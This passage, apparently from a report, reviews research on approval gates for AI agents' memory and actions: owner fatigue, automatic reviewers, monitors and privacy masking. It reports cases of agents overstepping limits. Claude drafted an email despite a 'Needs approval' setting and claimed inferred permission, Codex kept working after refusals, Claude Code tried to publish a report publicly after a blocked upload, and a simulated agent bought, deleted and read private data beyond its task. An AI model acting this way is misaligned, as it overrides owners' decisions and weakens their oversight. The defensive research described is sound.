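The 21 proposals have three main aims. Twelve try to save the user effort, for example by letting them write rules in plain English. Eleven state their rules in a precise formal language, so that each rule has only one meaning. Twelve enforce the rules deterministically, meaning that the same action always gets the same result. None fully achieves all three. The AC4A system comes close but does not spell out its formal language. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic enforcement but prompts the user too often.

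An ask-first rule for memory that is easy to write can be hard to enforce reliably. An owner can easily write "Ask before storing anything about my health", but software needs a model to recognise which notes concern health, and that model can make mistakes. A gate can guarantee that every write goes through the check and that every flagged write waits for an answer, but not that the check flags the right records.

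No one has proved that the enforcement code works, either. Eleven proposals have formal rules, but none includes a formally verified program to enforce them. Michael and Roesner think verifying the enforcement code would be worth the effort because it is a small part of an agent. For a memory gate, it might be enough to prove that no text reaches the store without an "allow" result or a matching approval.

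Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the commercial agents allow this, though sometimes incompletely. Michael and Roesner found no way within the Claude Cowork app to revoke its permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session starts without the permission, but an old session still has it when reopened.

In their most striking result, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on for email drafts. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They conclude that a model sometimes decides whether to ask, in effect acting as an automatic reviewer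 that the user can't turn off.

The commercial agents are closed-source and change often, so Michael and Roesner could only infer from the outside how they work, and Anthropic may have changed this behaviour since. Designers should check what a product does under each setting before relying on the label. An inferred permission may be harmless for an unsent draft, but for the diagnosis it would mean that mentioning epilepsy counts as agreeing to store it.

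### Keeping the exact value apart

SP-Mem (Wang et al.) and MemPrivacy (Chen et al.) protect sensitive data without asking the owner when they store it. Both put a cleaned record in the agent's ordinary memory instead of the exact value, but they protect against different risks.

SP-Mem is meant to stop an agent from retrieving private details it doesn't need. Depending on the type of data, it cleans a record by replacing a name with another, hiding all but the end of a number, replacing an amount with a range, or having a model write a more general description. A key links each cleaned record to its exact value in a protected store. When the owner makes a request, the system works out whether the task needs any private values. If so, it asks for consent and retrieves only those values. If the owner refuses, it answers from the cleaned records.

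Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem on 100 simulated users, each with 21 past conversations and 54 new requests. Some requests needed only preferences, and others needed private values, which the user either allowed or refused SP-Mem to access. Across four language models, SP-Mem never asked for permission when it didn't need to (a precision of 1.00), and it asked in 84% to 92% of the cases where it should have. When it failed to ask, it would normally have used the cleaned records, so the usual result would be a less useful answer rather than a leak.

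Ideally, SP-Mem would never reveal an exact private value when a request needs only preferences or when the user refuses access. It did so in 0.33% of answers to requests that needed only preferences, compared with 16% for a model that received the whole conversation history. When the user refused access, SP-Mem's rate was 1.12% for requests that needed only private values and 1.21% for those that also needed preferences.

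This protection didn't seem to make the answers worse. GPT-4.1 compared SP-Mem's answers with those of three other memory systems. When SP-Mem was allowed to use what it needed, its answers won or tied in 77% to 96% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the competitor and the quality judged. These figures include ties, so they are higher than the win rates alone. SP-Mem did less well at completing the task when compared with a model that had the whole history, winning or tying in 45% to 71% of comparisons.

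The leak test looked only for exact values. If SP-Mem turned "epilepsy" into "a neurological condition", the test would count it as protected, but an employer or insurer could still learn a good deal from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that general descriptions may identify someone. Their list of 37 private types also has no entry for passwords, so SP-Mem would store the database password unchanged in searchable memory unless the designer extended the list.

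MemPrivacy protects the owner's data from the company that runs the agent's memory in the cloud. Michael and Roesner found that only one of 21 proposals considered this risk. Before a message leaves the owner's device, a small model on the device replaces each private detail with a label such as EMAIL_1. The device keeps a table of the labels and the real values. The cloud service can store and process "send the invoice to EMAIL_1", and the device restores the real address in the reply.

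Replacing sensitive data with labels that show its type preserves more meaning than blanking it out. Chen and colleagues tested this with three existing memory systems, LangMem, Mem0 and Memobase, using 615 questions about 40 artificial users and roughly 560 about another 20. They report that MemPrivacy reduced the systems' performance by at most 1.6%, less than other masking methods did.

Hiding some facts might make the agent's answers less useful than hiding others. A cloud model that receives only DIAGNOSIS_1 can't work out that hire cars are a bad idea, so it would need a separate, unprotected instruction to avoid them. Chen and colleagues found that the best of the small detection models took about 2 seconds on one test set and 0.4 on the other, but they used a data-centre processor, and a phone would probably be slower. Their detection results also matter, because any private detail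 the small model misses goes to the cloud in full.

### From asking about storage to asking about use

Neither system asks the owner before storing the exact value. SP-Mem asks before using it, and MemPrivacy relies on a protection level the owner chose in advance instead of asking.

When the agent asks before using a value instead of before storing it, the owner knows what the value is for and isn't asked about values the agent never needs. This can lead to fewer questions or more. If the agent stores ten values and needs only two, the owner is spared questions about the other eight. But if the agent needs a passport number for twenty bookings, it could ask twenty times, when one question about storage would have been enough.

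SP-Mem also asks the owner only after the exposure has begun. The exact value may have been in the protected store for a year by then, and refusing one use doesn't delete it.

An ask-first rule also covers writing the exact value to a protected store and writing a cleaned version that still reveals something sensitive. A designer can combine the approaches by having the agent ask once whether it may keep the passport number in the protected store, and again before it first sends the number to someone new. For the diagnosis, the owner could approve storing "no hire cars" in ordinary memory and keep the medical term out of both stores. A password manager can hold the database password and supply it to the reporting program without showing it to the model.

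### Testing the gate

A designer can test a gate by planting sensitive data and then checking whether the agent stored it. The test needs invented data, test accounts and a copy of the agent with an empty memory, so that a failure harms nobody.

First the designer prepares a set of sensitive items that the agent should ask about and a set of harmless items that it should store without asking. Each sensitive item should contain something unique, such as an invented clinic or project name, so that a text search can find it in any store. The designer should separately count items under a "never" rule, such as passwords, because any copy of them in memory is a failure, even if the agent asked first.

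The items should reach the agent in all the ways real data would, including through chat messages, emails, settings files and search results. Some should be reworded or encoded. Some sessions should be long enough to trigger compaction, which Yue's small inbox never did. Others should involve helper agents and the nightly summary. The designer should also have the owner approve some requests, refuse others, edit a few and leave the rest unanswered, and should make the gate crash during a few writes.

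After the background jobs have run, the designer searches every store for the unique strings: notes, profile, files, index, logs, transcripts and backups. Because a summary may reword a fact, someone also has to read the new memory entries. The designer then calculates two rates:

- The miss rate is the number of sensitive records stored without a question, divided by the number of sensitive records that the agent or its software tried to store.
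- The rate of needless questions is the number of questions about harmless records, divided by the number of harmless records that the agent tried to store.

The denominators count only attempted writes. If the agent reads an email about a divorce and never tries to save anything from it, the email hasn't tested the gate, and counting it as a success would overstate how well the gate works. To get enough attempts, the designer can also send proposed records directly to the gate. These direct tests measure how well the gate detects sensitive data, while the full sessions test whether every write reaches it.

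The test should also compare each stored record with the text that the simulated owner approved, and check that memory contains no records for which the owner refused or didn't answer the request. If the product has permission settings, the designer can do as Michael and Roesner did and repeat the same tasks in a fresh session under each setting, then revoke the permission and try again. They found the draft that Claude created without approval this way.

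A test that finds no missed writes only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. As with sampling an agent's memory, if the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. After 300 trials with no misses, the designer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss in 300 trials raises that limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

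This works only if the trials are independent. Three hundred versions of "I have epilepsy" with different names test little more than one sentence, and the gate might catch them all but miss "the neurologist confirmed it". The limit also applies only to the mix of items tested. If the 300 trials cover ten kinds of sensitive data equally, each kind gets 30, and no misses in 30 trials shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 9.5%. That isn't much reassurance for something like another person's medical secret. The designer should run more trials on the kinds of data that could do the most harm, and repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the memory software changes.

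## Putting the question so that the owner can judge it

A gate can pass all of these tests and still let an assistant store records its owner didn't want, because a hurried or confused owner may give the wrong answer. How many unwanted records the owner stops depends on what the request shows, which answers it allows, when it arrives and how many requests came before it.

### What a request should show

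A poor request for the epilepsy diagnosis might read:

> The assistant would like to update its memory to serve you better. Allow? Yes / No

The owner can't tell from this that the record concerns their health. A better request would look like this:

> Store this health information about you? "Owner has epilepsy, diagnosed this month."
>
> Source: your message this morning about moving Thursday's call.
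>
> Reason given by the assistant: to book trains instead of hire cars.
>
> Where and how long: the assistant's notes on this computer, for 12 months.
>
> Who can read it: the assistant and its helper agents, anyone who can log in to this computer, and the company that runs the model whenever the assistant uses the note.
>
> Undo: you can delete the note at any time. Backups may keep a copy for another 30 days.
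>
> Store only "no hire cars" / Store as written / Keep for a week / Don't store

The exact text lets the owner catch mistakes, such as a suspected illness recorded as a diagnosis. The source line shows whether the fact came from the owner, a friend's email or the agent's own guess. The gate can fill in most of the request from its own records and settings. Only the reason has to come from the agent, and the request labels it as the agent's, because a manipulated agent could give an innocent-sounding reason for storing anything.

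The line about undoing needs the most care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, followed by a survey of 115. Participants considered whether an action could be undone when deciding on a request, and the paper suggests showing this in the prompt. Storing a memory record can become harder to undo as it is copied into summaries and profile entries. If the software can't delete those copies too, the request should say so.

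Longer requests take longer to read, so a designer needs to know whether the extra information changes people's decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who reviewed the actions of an agent handling email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer used one of four designs and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the agent had copied raw invoice rows into the file it was about to send. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked ordinary, so the request itself showed no sign of the problem.

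| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

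Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals further, from 39 to 29 out of 120, but with only 20 people per design this could be chance. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. Since half of the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than an owner whose assistant usually behaves well.

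Stating the combined effect would be particularly useful when facts that look harmless reveal something together. A request to store the clinic's street address could add: "With the Tuesday appointments and the hire-car rule already in memory, this address suggests that you have epilepsy." However, Hossain and colleagues found no benefit for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the linked design. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, which is another reason to propose storing only the district.

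The statement can also be wrong, and an owner who trusts it may stop checking the details. Hossain and colleagues therefore linked each claim to the recorded events behind it and showed missing evidence as missing. They didn't test whether people notice a false statement, but they say the next study needs to. A gate that can't trace where a fact came from should similarly write "source unknown" instead of using the agent's guess.

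At the median reading times in this study, 97 requests would take about 26 minutes with short descriptions and 54 minutes with linked facts. An owner might accept the longer version a few times a week but not twenty times a day.

### Answers beyond yes and no

An owner who can only say yes or no to the diagnosis has to choose between losing the travel advice and storing a medical record. Other answers can give them most of the benefit with less exposure:

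- Store a version without the sensitive part. The diagnosis becomes "no hire cars", and the friend's divorce becomes "invite separately".
- Store it without the name. This suits facts about other people, but the gate should check the result, because "a colleague in the Leeds office is in rehab" may still identify someone.
- Keep it for a week. The gate sets an expiry date and applies it to any summary or profile entry made from the record.
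- Use it for this task only. The fact stays in the working context and the gate writes nothing to persistent memory.
- Change the text. The owner edits the record, and the gate checks the new wording before storing it.

Some workplace software already lets owners edit a change before it is made. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes agents that update other systems, such as a sales database. Before a change, the owner sees the app, the record if known and a short description. Clicking "Allow" opens an editable preview for supported actions but performs others immediately, including creating Google and Microsoft documents. Designers of a memory gate should avoid making one button do two different things, because an owner who has learned to expect a preview may click it before checking what will be stored.

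Many products also offer "always allow", which turns one answer into a standing rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews 21 agent products and finds that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. It warns that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and that no product has a principled way to narrow it again. A request to store something in memory could offer "never store this kind of thing" and leave "always store" to the settings page, because an owner who clicks "never" in haste loses some convenience, while a hasty "always" could let the agent store years of health records.

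Each extra answer also makes the request longer. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study could only approve or deny, so the results don't show whether more choices lead to better decisions. Three or four answers suited to the record are probably enough, with the least revealing one first and none selected in advance.

### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review an agent's requests. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve individual commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the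 text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automatic reviewer, a model that judges commands in the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Of the 116 commands it missed, the testers stopped only 6, or about 5%. At that rate, a person would add little as a second check after the automatic reviewer.

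People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and people who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

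In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the low rejection rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. The higher rate for plans suggests that users still read some requests closely. A plan is a single decision about work the user cares about, and it is usually easier to understand than a shell command. But people may also reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous, so they wouldn't necessarily refuse 39% of memory writes presented as a plan.

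The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied directly to memory, for several reasons. Anthropic makes both the agent and the automatic reviewer, and it published the study to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk. Owners might do better than the testers because any owner understands "has epilepsy", while the testers judged commands, which can be hard to read even for a programmer. They might also do worse, because a note looks less alarming than a command that deletes a database.

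Other experiments found fewer bad approvals. In Yan's simulated day of agent work, people who reviewed actions one by one approved 40% of those that exceeded the agent's task. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests, depending on the design. Anthropic's testers approved 86%. The tasks differed too much to compare the results directly, but people in every experiment still approved many bad requests.

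People's own accounts help explain why. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate how carefully they read.

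In the same survey, about 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they look harder when a request is unexpected. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Naming the kind of data in the first line, as in "Store this health information about you?", might therefore prompt even a skimming owner to stop. The designer should use that wording only for sensitive records, because owners will learn to ignore it if it also appears in requests to store notes about meeting times.

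Some people stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these, in two ways (some reports involved both). In 80, agents acted on automatic approval, for example because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine command, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. People seldom publish a report about a bad request they refused, so the figure of 105 can't be used to work out how often user review fails. It does show that too many prompts can leave a person with no protection. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned on a mode that skips permission checks or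 clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### What happens to 97 requests

In the earlier example of a gate's errors, 1,000 proposed writes led to 97 requests. Suppose the owner would, on reflection, refuse 20 of these and approve the other 77. If they catch 13.6% of the 20, they stop about three, and the gate stores the other 17 as approved. The table applies the rates from the two experiments.

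| How well the owner reviews | Unwanted records stored, out of 20 | Wanted records refused, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Like Anthropic's testers overall | 17 | Not measured |
| Like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 19 | Not measured |
| Like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a short description | 11 | 6 |
| Like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with linked facts | 5 | 11 |

The last row is probably optimistic, since those volunteers judged only 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Even so, the difference between 5 and 17 shows how much depends on the owner's attention. With linked facts, the owner stops six more unwanted records than with a short description but also turns away about five more useful ones (right-hand column). For memory, this is usually worthwhile, because the owner can mention a useful fact again.

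An unwanted record that the owner approved can do more harm than one that the gate missed. Someone who checks the memory later will see the approval and may leave the record alone. The agent may also treat the approval as permission to use the record, or as evidence that the owner would approve similar ones. The log should therefore keep the exact request that the owner saw and how long it was on the screen, since an approval given in one second is weak evidence of what the owner wanted.

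A designer can measure how carefully an owner reviews requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying agents plant known errors among the requests and check whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers look at them. If the workload is too high, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

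A personal assistant has only one reviewer, so the gate would have to limit the requests. Frequent tests would add to the fatigue they measure, but the owner could agree to an occasional one, such as a request to store a diagnosis they don't have. The gate would not store the false record even if the owner approved it, and would reveal the test afterwards. Ten tests give only a rough estimate, but an owner who approves eight of them clearly isn't reading the requests. The gate should then ask less often and leave more records out.

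### Asking at once, in a batch or once per plan

Before AI agents existed, phone makers had to decide when to ask owners for permission. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the owner installed it. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and others, which found that few people paid attention to these screens or understood them. Android later began asking for some permissions when an app first needed them, such as when it first used the camera. This made the purpose of the permission clearer but could interrupt the owner.

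An assistant can ask about a record as soon as it comes up, ask about several together at the end of the session, or present a storage plan before starting a task.

| Timing | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The owner remembers the context | Interrupts the work and hides how records combine | Facts that another session needs soon |
| In a batch | One interruption, with related records side by side | A long list invites skimming | Most sensitive records |
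| Once per plan | The owner can refuse a kind of storage before the agent gathers the data | Can't cover facts that nobody expected | Long tasks such as planning a trip |

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent should pause during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

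Zhou and colleagues modeled this pattern. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. Each check takes time, but delaying a check leaves more steps to search and redo if something went wrong. The model works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total time.

They then tested the model with 48 people, who each supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when people checked at the points the model chose, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review. Checking along the way saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the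 mistake came late. Of the participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

The agent can still ask about memory writes in a batch despite this result. The early checks save time because a mistake affects everything the agent does afterwards, but a wrong record does no further damage to memory while the gate is holding it, because it can't get into a summary or a profile entry. The model also counts only time, and assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes can do other kinds of harm, including privacy breaches. They suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems, and an ask-first rule is one such check.

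Zhong and colleagues apply the batch approach to files. Their system, YoloFS, holds every change an agent makes to the owner's files until the owner reviews them at the end of the session. The owner can accept the changes, discard them or leave them pending, and the agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS asks immediately only about access that can't be undone, such as reading a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it matched the normal success rate of 99% with fewer interactions. In 11 further tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the owner could still reject the harmful changes. These results don't show how carefully people would read a final list.

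Batching can bring back approval fatigue if twenty records appear above one "approve all" button. The gate should instead group related records, put the most sensitive first and require a separate answer for each sensitive one. Groups of five would reduce 97 interruptions to 20. An always-on assistant's session has no natural end, so the owner could choose a time, such as after dinner, to review the day's requests together.

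A plan works well for data the agent expects to need. Before arranging a trip, the assistant could propose to keep the passport's expiry date and the hotel booking until the owner returns, and nothing about health. If the owner then mentions epilepsy, approval of the plan doesn't cover it, so the assistant adds the diagnosis to the next batch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends a preview of the plan and a separate confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

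The agent has to ask immediately only if waiting would do harm. For example, it can't wait until evening to ask about sharing a peanut allergy with another session that is about to order lunch, but it can wait to ask the question about epilepsy.

### When nobody answers

If the owner doesn't answer a request, the agent must leave its memory unchanged. It is harder to decide what the agent should do while it waits, especially overnight or when its owner is away. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people using OpenClaw. Users usually described finding what they valued in what the agent delivered, but mostly not in supervising it. Reddit users aren't typical owners, but the pattern suggests that a background agent needs a way to ask that doesn't depend on constant supervision.

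Glean's approach is only partly suitable for memory. Its approval screen works only in interactive sessions. In scheduled and background runs, the agent may perform a small set of write actions without confirmation. If the owner has an inbox for the agent, Glean can notify them there when a background run is waiting for approval. An ask-first rule can use the inbox but can't exempt background runs, because a diagnosis is just as sensitive when the agent stores it during one.

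Suppose the assistant reads the friend's message about the divorce at 2 am and proposes a note. The gate puts the request in the inbox, and the assistant continues with the rest of the mail. In the morning the owner sees one notification for everything that arrived overnight. If they don't answer within, say, three days, the gate deletes the held text. A notification on a locked phone should show only that the assistant has a question, since "Store that Sam is getting divorced?" would reveal the secret to anyone nearby.

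A short deadline protects the held data but may lose something useful while the owner is on holiday. The designer can set different deadlines for different kinds of data and let the owner pause the agent's note-taking while they are away. One reminder is reasonable. If the reminders continue until the owner says yes, the owner may approve the record just to stop them.

The log should show whether the owner refused a request or just didn't answer it. An owner who didn't answer a request about an allergy may not have seen it, so the agent may ask again when the allergy next matters. If the owner refused, the agent needs a stronger reason to ask again, because the owner has already made a decision.

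### When the agent tries another way after a no

Agents look for another route when something blocks them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while debugging with it. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use of Claude Code, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked the attempt.

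When owners refuse a record, they often want the assistant to try another way. If they refuse to store "has epilepsy", the assistant can reasonably propose "no hire cars", but it might also propose "takes epilepsy medication" or "sees a neurologist every month", which record the diagnosis in other words. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For memory, the owner could choose whether a refusal covers this wording, this fact in any form or everything on the topic. If they don't specify, the gate should default to the fact in any form, because most people who refuse a record object to its content.

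The gate then has to recognise a reworded version without keeping a copy of the diagnosis for comparison, which it can do by tracking where records come from. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built gives each new file the history of all its inputs. If the agent makes file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the history L(z′) includes at least L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ). A gate could give the message in which the owner mentioned epilepsy a mark that identifies the message but doesn't contain the diagnosis. Every candidate record made from that message would inherit the mark.

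In a test without human reviewers, this monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the researchers removed the links between files, the monitor caught 60% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. The test used scripted cases and assumed that the monitor could see everything the agent did.

Inherited marks can also spread too far. The evening summary draws on the whole day's conversation, so it would inherit the mark from one refused message, and the gate would block the entire summary. The software should remove refused passages before the summariser reads the transcript. It also needs to let "no hire cars" through as a new request if the owner refused only the diagnosis itself.

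Even an attentive owner may eventually approve an unwanted record if the agent keeps asking. Suppose the owner refuses such a record 90% of the time and the agent proposes it five times in different words. If each answer is independent, the chance of five refusals is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the record gets into memory 41% of the time. After a refusal, the gate should block further requests about the same fact for the rest of the session and allow a new one only if the owner raises the matter again or a new task makes it relevant. The new request should mention the earlier refusal.

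## Replacing some questions with standing rules, predictions or automatic review

An owner who has refused three times to let an agent store the same diagnosis would probably have preferred to refuse once for good. The agent can ask less often if the owner sets standing rules in advance, if software predicts the owner's answers from earlier ones, or if an automatic reviewer decides in the owner's place. These methods give the owner different amounts of control. The owner makes the decision under a standing rule, while prediction software only estimates what the owner would decide, and an automatic reviewer mostly applies criteria that its developer wrote.

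### Rules that owners write for themselves

Besides testing how well a model labels tools, Yan studied whether people are better protected when they write their own rules. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each supervised the same agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, in which it sorted an inbox, got the user to the airport and finished some trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach: the agent phoned the airport, added travel insurance, bought a lounge pass, permanently deleted an old timesheet, posted publicly that the user was travelling, read bank transactions and read private messages.

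One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. The model let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 people wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing allow, ask or never for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

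The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that approved every action and 54% for the group with model review. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that owners' rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of every action, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The adjusted gap between owners' rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in every group.

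The rules performed badly because most of them only told the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions that they covered. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). People who were asked about every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

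The rules for private information come closest to an ask-first rule for memory. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow".

| What the agent read without being told to | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved after model review | Approved under an "ask" rule | Went ahead among all 35 rule-writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 49% |
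| Private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 54% |

The 65% and 74% exaggerate the difference between the groups because they leave out the ten people who chose "never", who saw no prompt and were probably the most cautious. The last column counts everyone who wrote rules, and it still shows more reading of private data than in the group that approved every action.

Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so the study can't explain the higher approval rates. People may have felt that their rules had already protected them. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, so an owner's sense of control is a poor test of whether a gate works.

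Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average. It didn't reliably save time over a single day, because setting up the rules took time too. An owner who kept the same rules for months would save more.

The results have several limits. The day was scripted, and nobody's real accounts or money were at risk. Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited 19 more people only for the group that wrote rules, bringing it to 35. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The agent also read private data without storing any. Both private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, whereas a real assistant sometimes has to read a message or a bank record to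 do its job.

### When "never" works better than "ask"

Yan's results on "ask" rules apply directly to an ask-first rule for sensitive data. Such a rule protects the owner only as well as the owner's later answers do, even if it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". If the rule for passwords is "ask", a tired owner can still approve storing one. "Never" is safer wherever the owner has no good reason to say yes.

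Broad categories lead people to choose "ask". Before the simulated day, participants had answered two example questions in each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. A memory category such as "health" has the same problem, since it covers both a peanut allergy and an HIV test. An owner could decide more in advance with narrower rules, such as storing food allergies without asking, never storing test results and asking about other health matters.

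Yan suggests showing people what an "ask" rule would send back to them before they choose it. A memory gate could do this with the owner's history, for example by showing that the rule would have triggered nine questions last month. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. A countdown wouldn't work for sensitive records, because it would treat an owner's silence as approval.

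Standing rules leave the owner with most of their control, provided the owner can find and change them. But the owner gives up the chance to judge each case on its details. Even the few "never" rules in Yan's study blocked 11 necessary actions.

### Predicting the owner's answer

If an owner doesn't want to write rules, their past choices may already show what those rules would be. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a program that predicts whether a person would let an agent share a piece of data (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2025).

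They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a future personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. Each request named the task, the tool and the data the tool would receive. People could choose to always share, share this time but be asked again, refuse this time but be asked again, or never share. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need. On average, people chose "always" for 34% of decisions and "never" for 11%. For the other 55%, they wanted the assistant to ask again, so like Yan's participants, they mostly avoided a lasting decision.

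The program combines two methods:

- A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a short description of the person and their past decisions. The description covers age, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The model predicts the answer to a new request and states how confident it is.
- Collaborative filtering, a technique that online shops use for recommendations, learns from people who answered similarly. It gives each person u and each request r a list of numbers, e(u) and e(r), and multiplies them together as the dot product e(u)·e(r). A higher result means that the person is more likely to share.

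The program adds the most confident results of the filtering to the language model's instructions as further examples. The language model then makes the final prediction.

Wu and colleagues tested the program on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, hiding a fifth of the questions at a time. It predicted 85.1% of the hidden decisions correctly. People had said yes in 69% of these decisions, so always predicting yes would have scored 69%. The program scored slightly less than that, 66.9%, when it had none of the person's past decisions, and 77.7% when it had their answers to between one and four questions. The gain therefore comes mostly from the person's own history, and a new owner would have to answer questions for a while before the predictions were useful.

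The predictor would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. When it answered only if its confidence was high, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of the requests. Out of 100 requests, it would answer about 26 and get one or two wrong, leaving the owner to answer the other 74.

The predictor's accuracy also depended on the kind of data, and it saves the most questions where the agent hardly needed to ask. It was right every time for hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59% of the time for payment details and 62% for personal identification numbers. Most of its mistakes with these two were refusals to share something the person would have shared, which is the less harmful error. People disagreed most about account credentials, so other people's answers are little help in predicting one person's.

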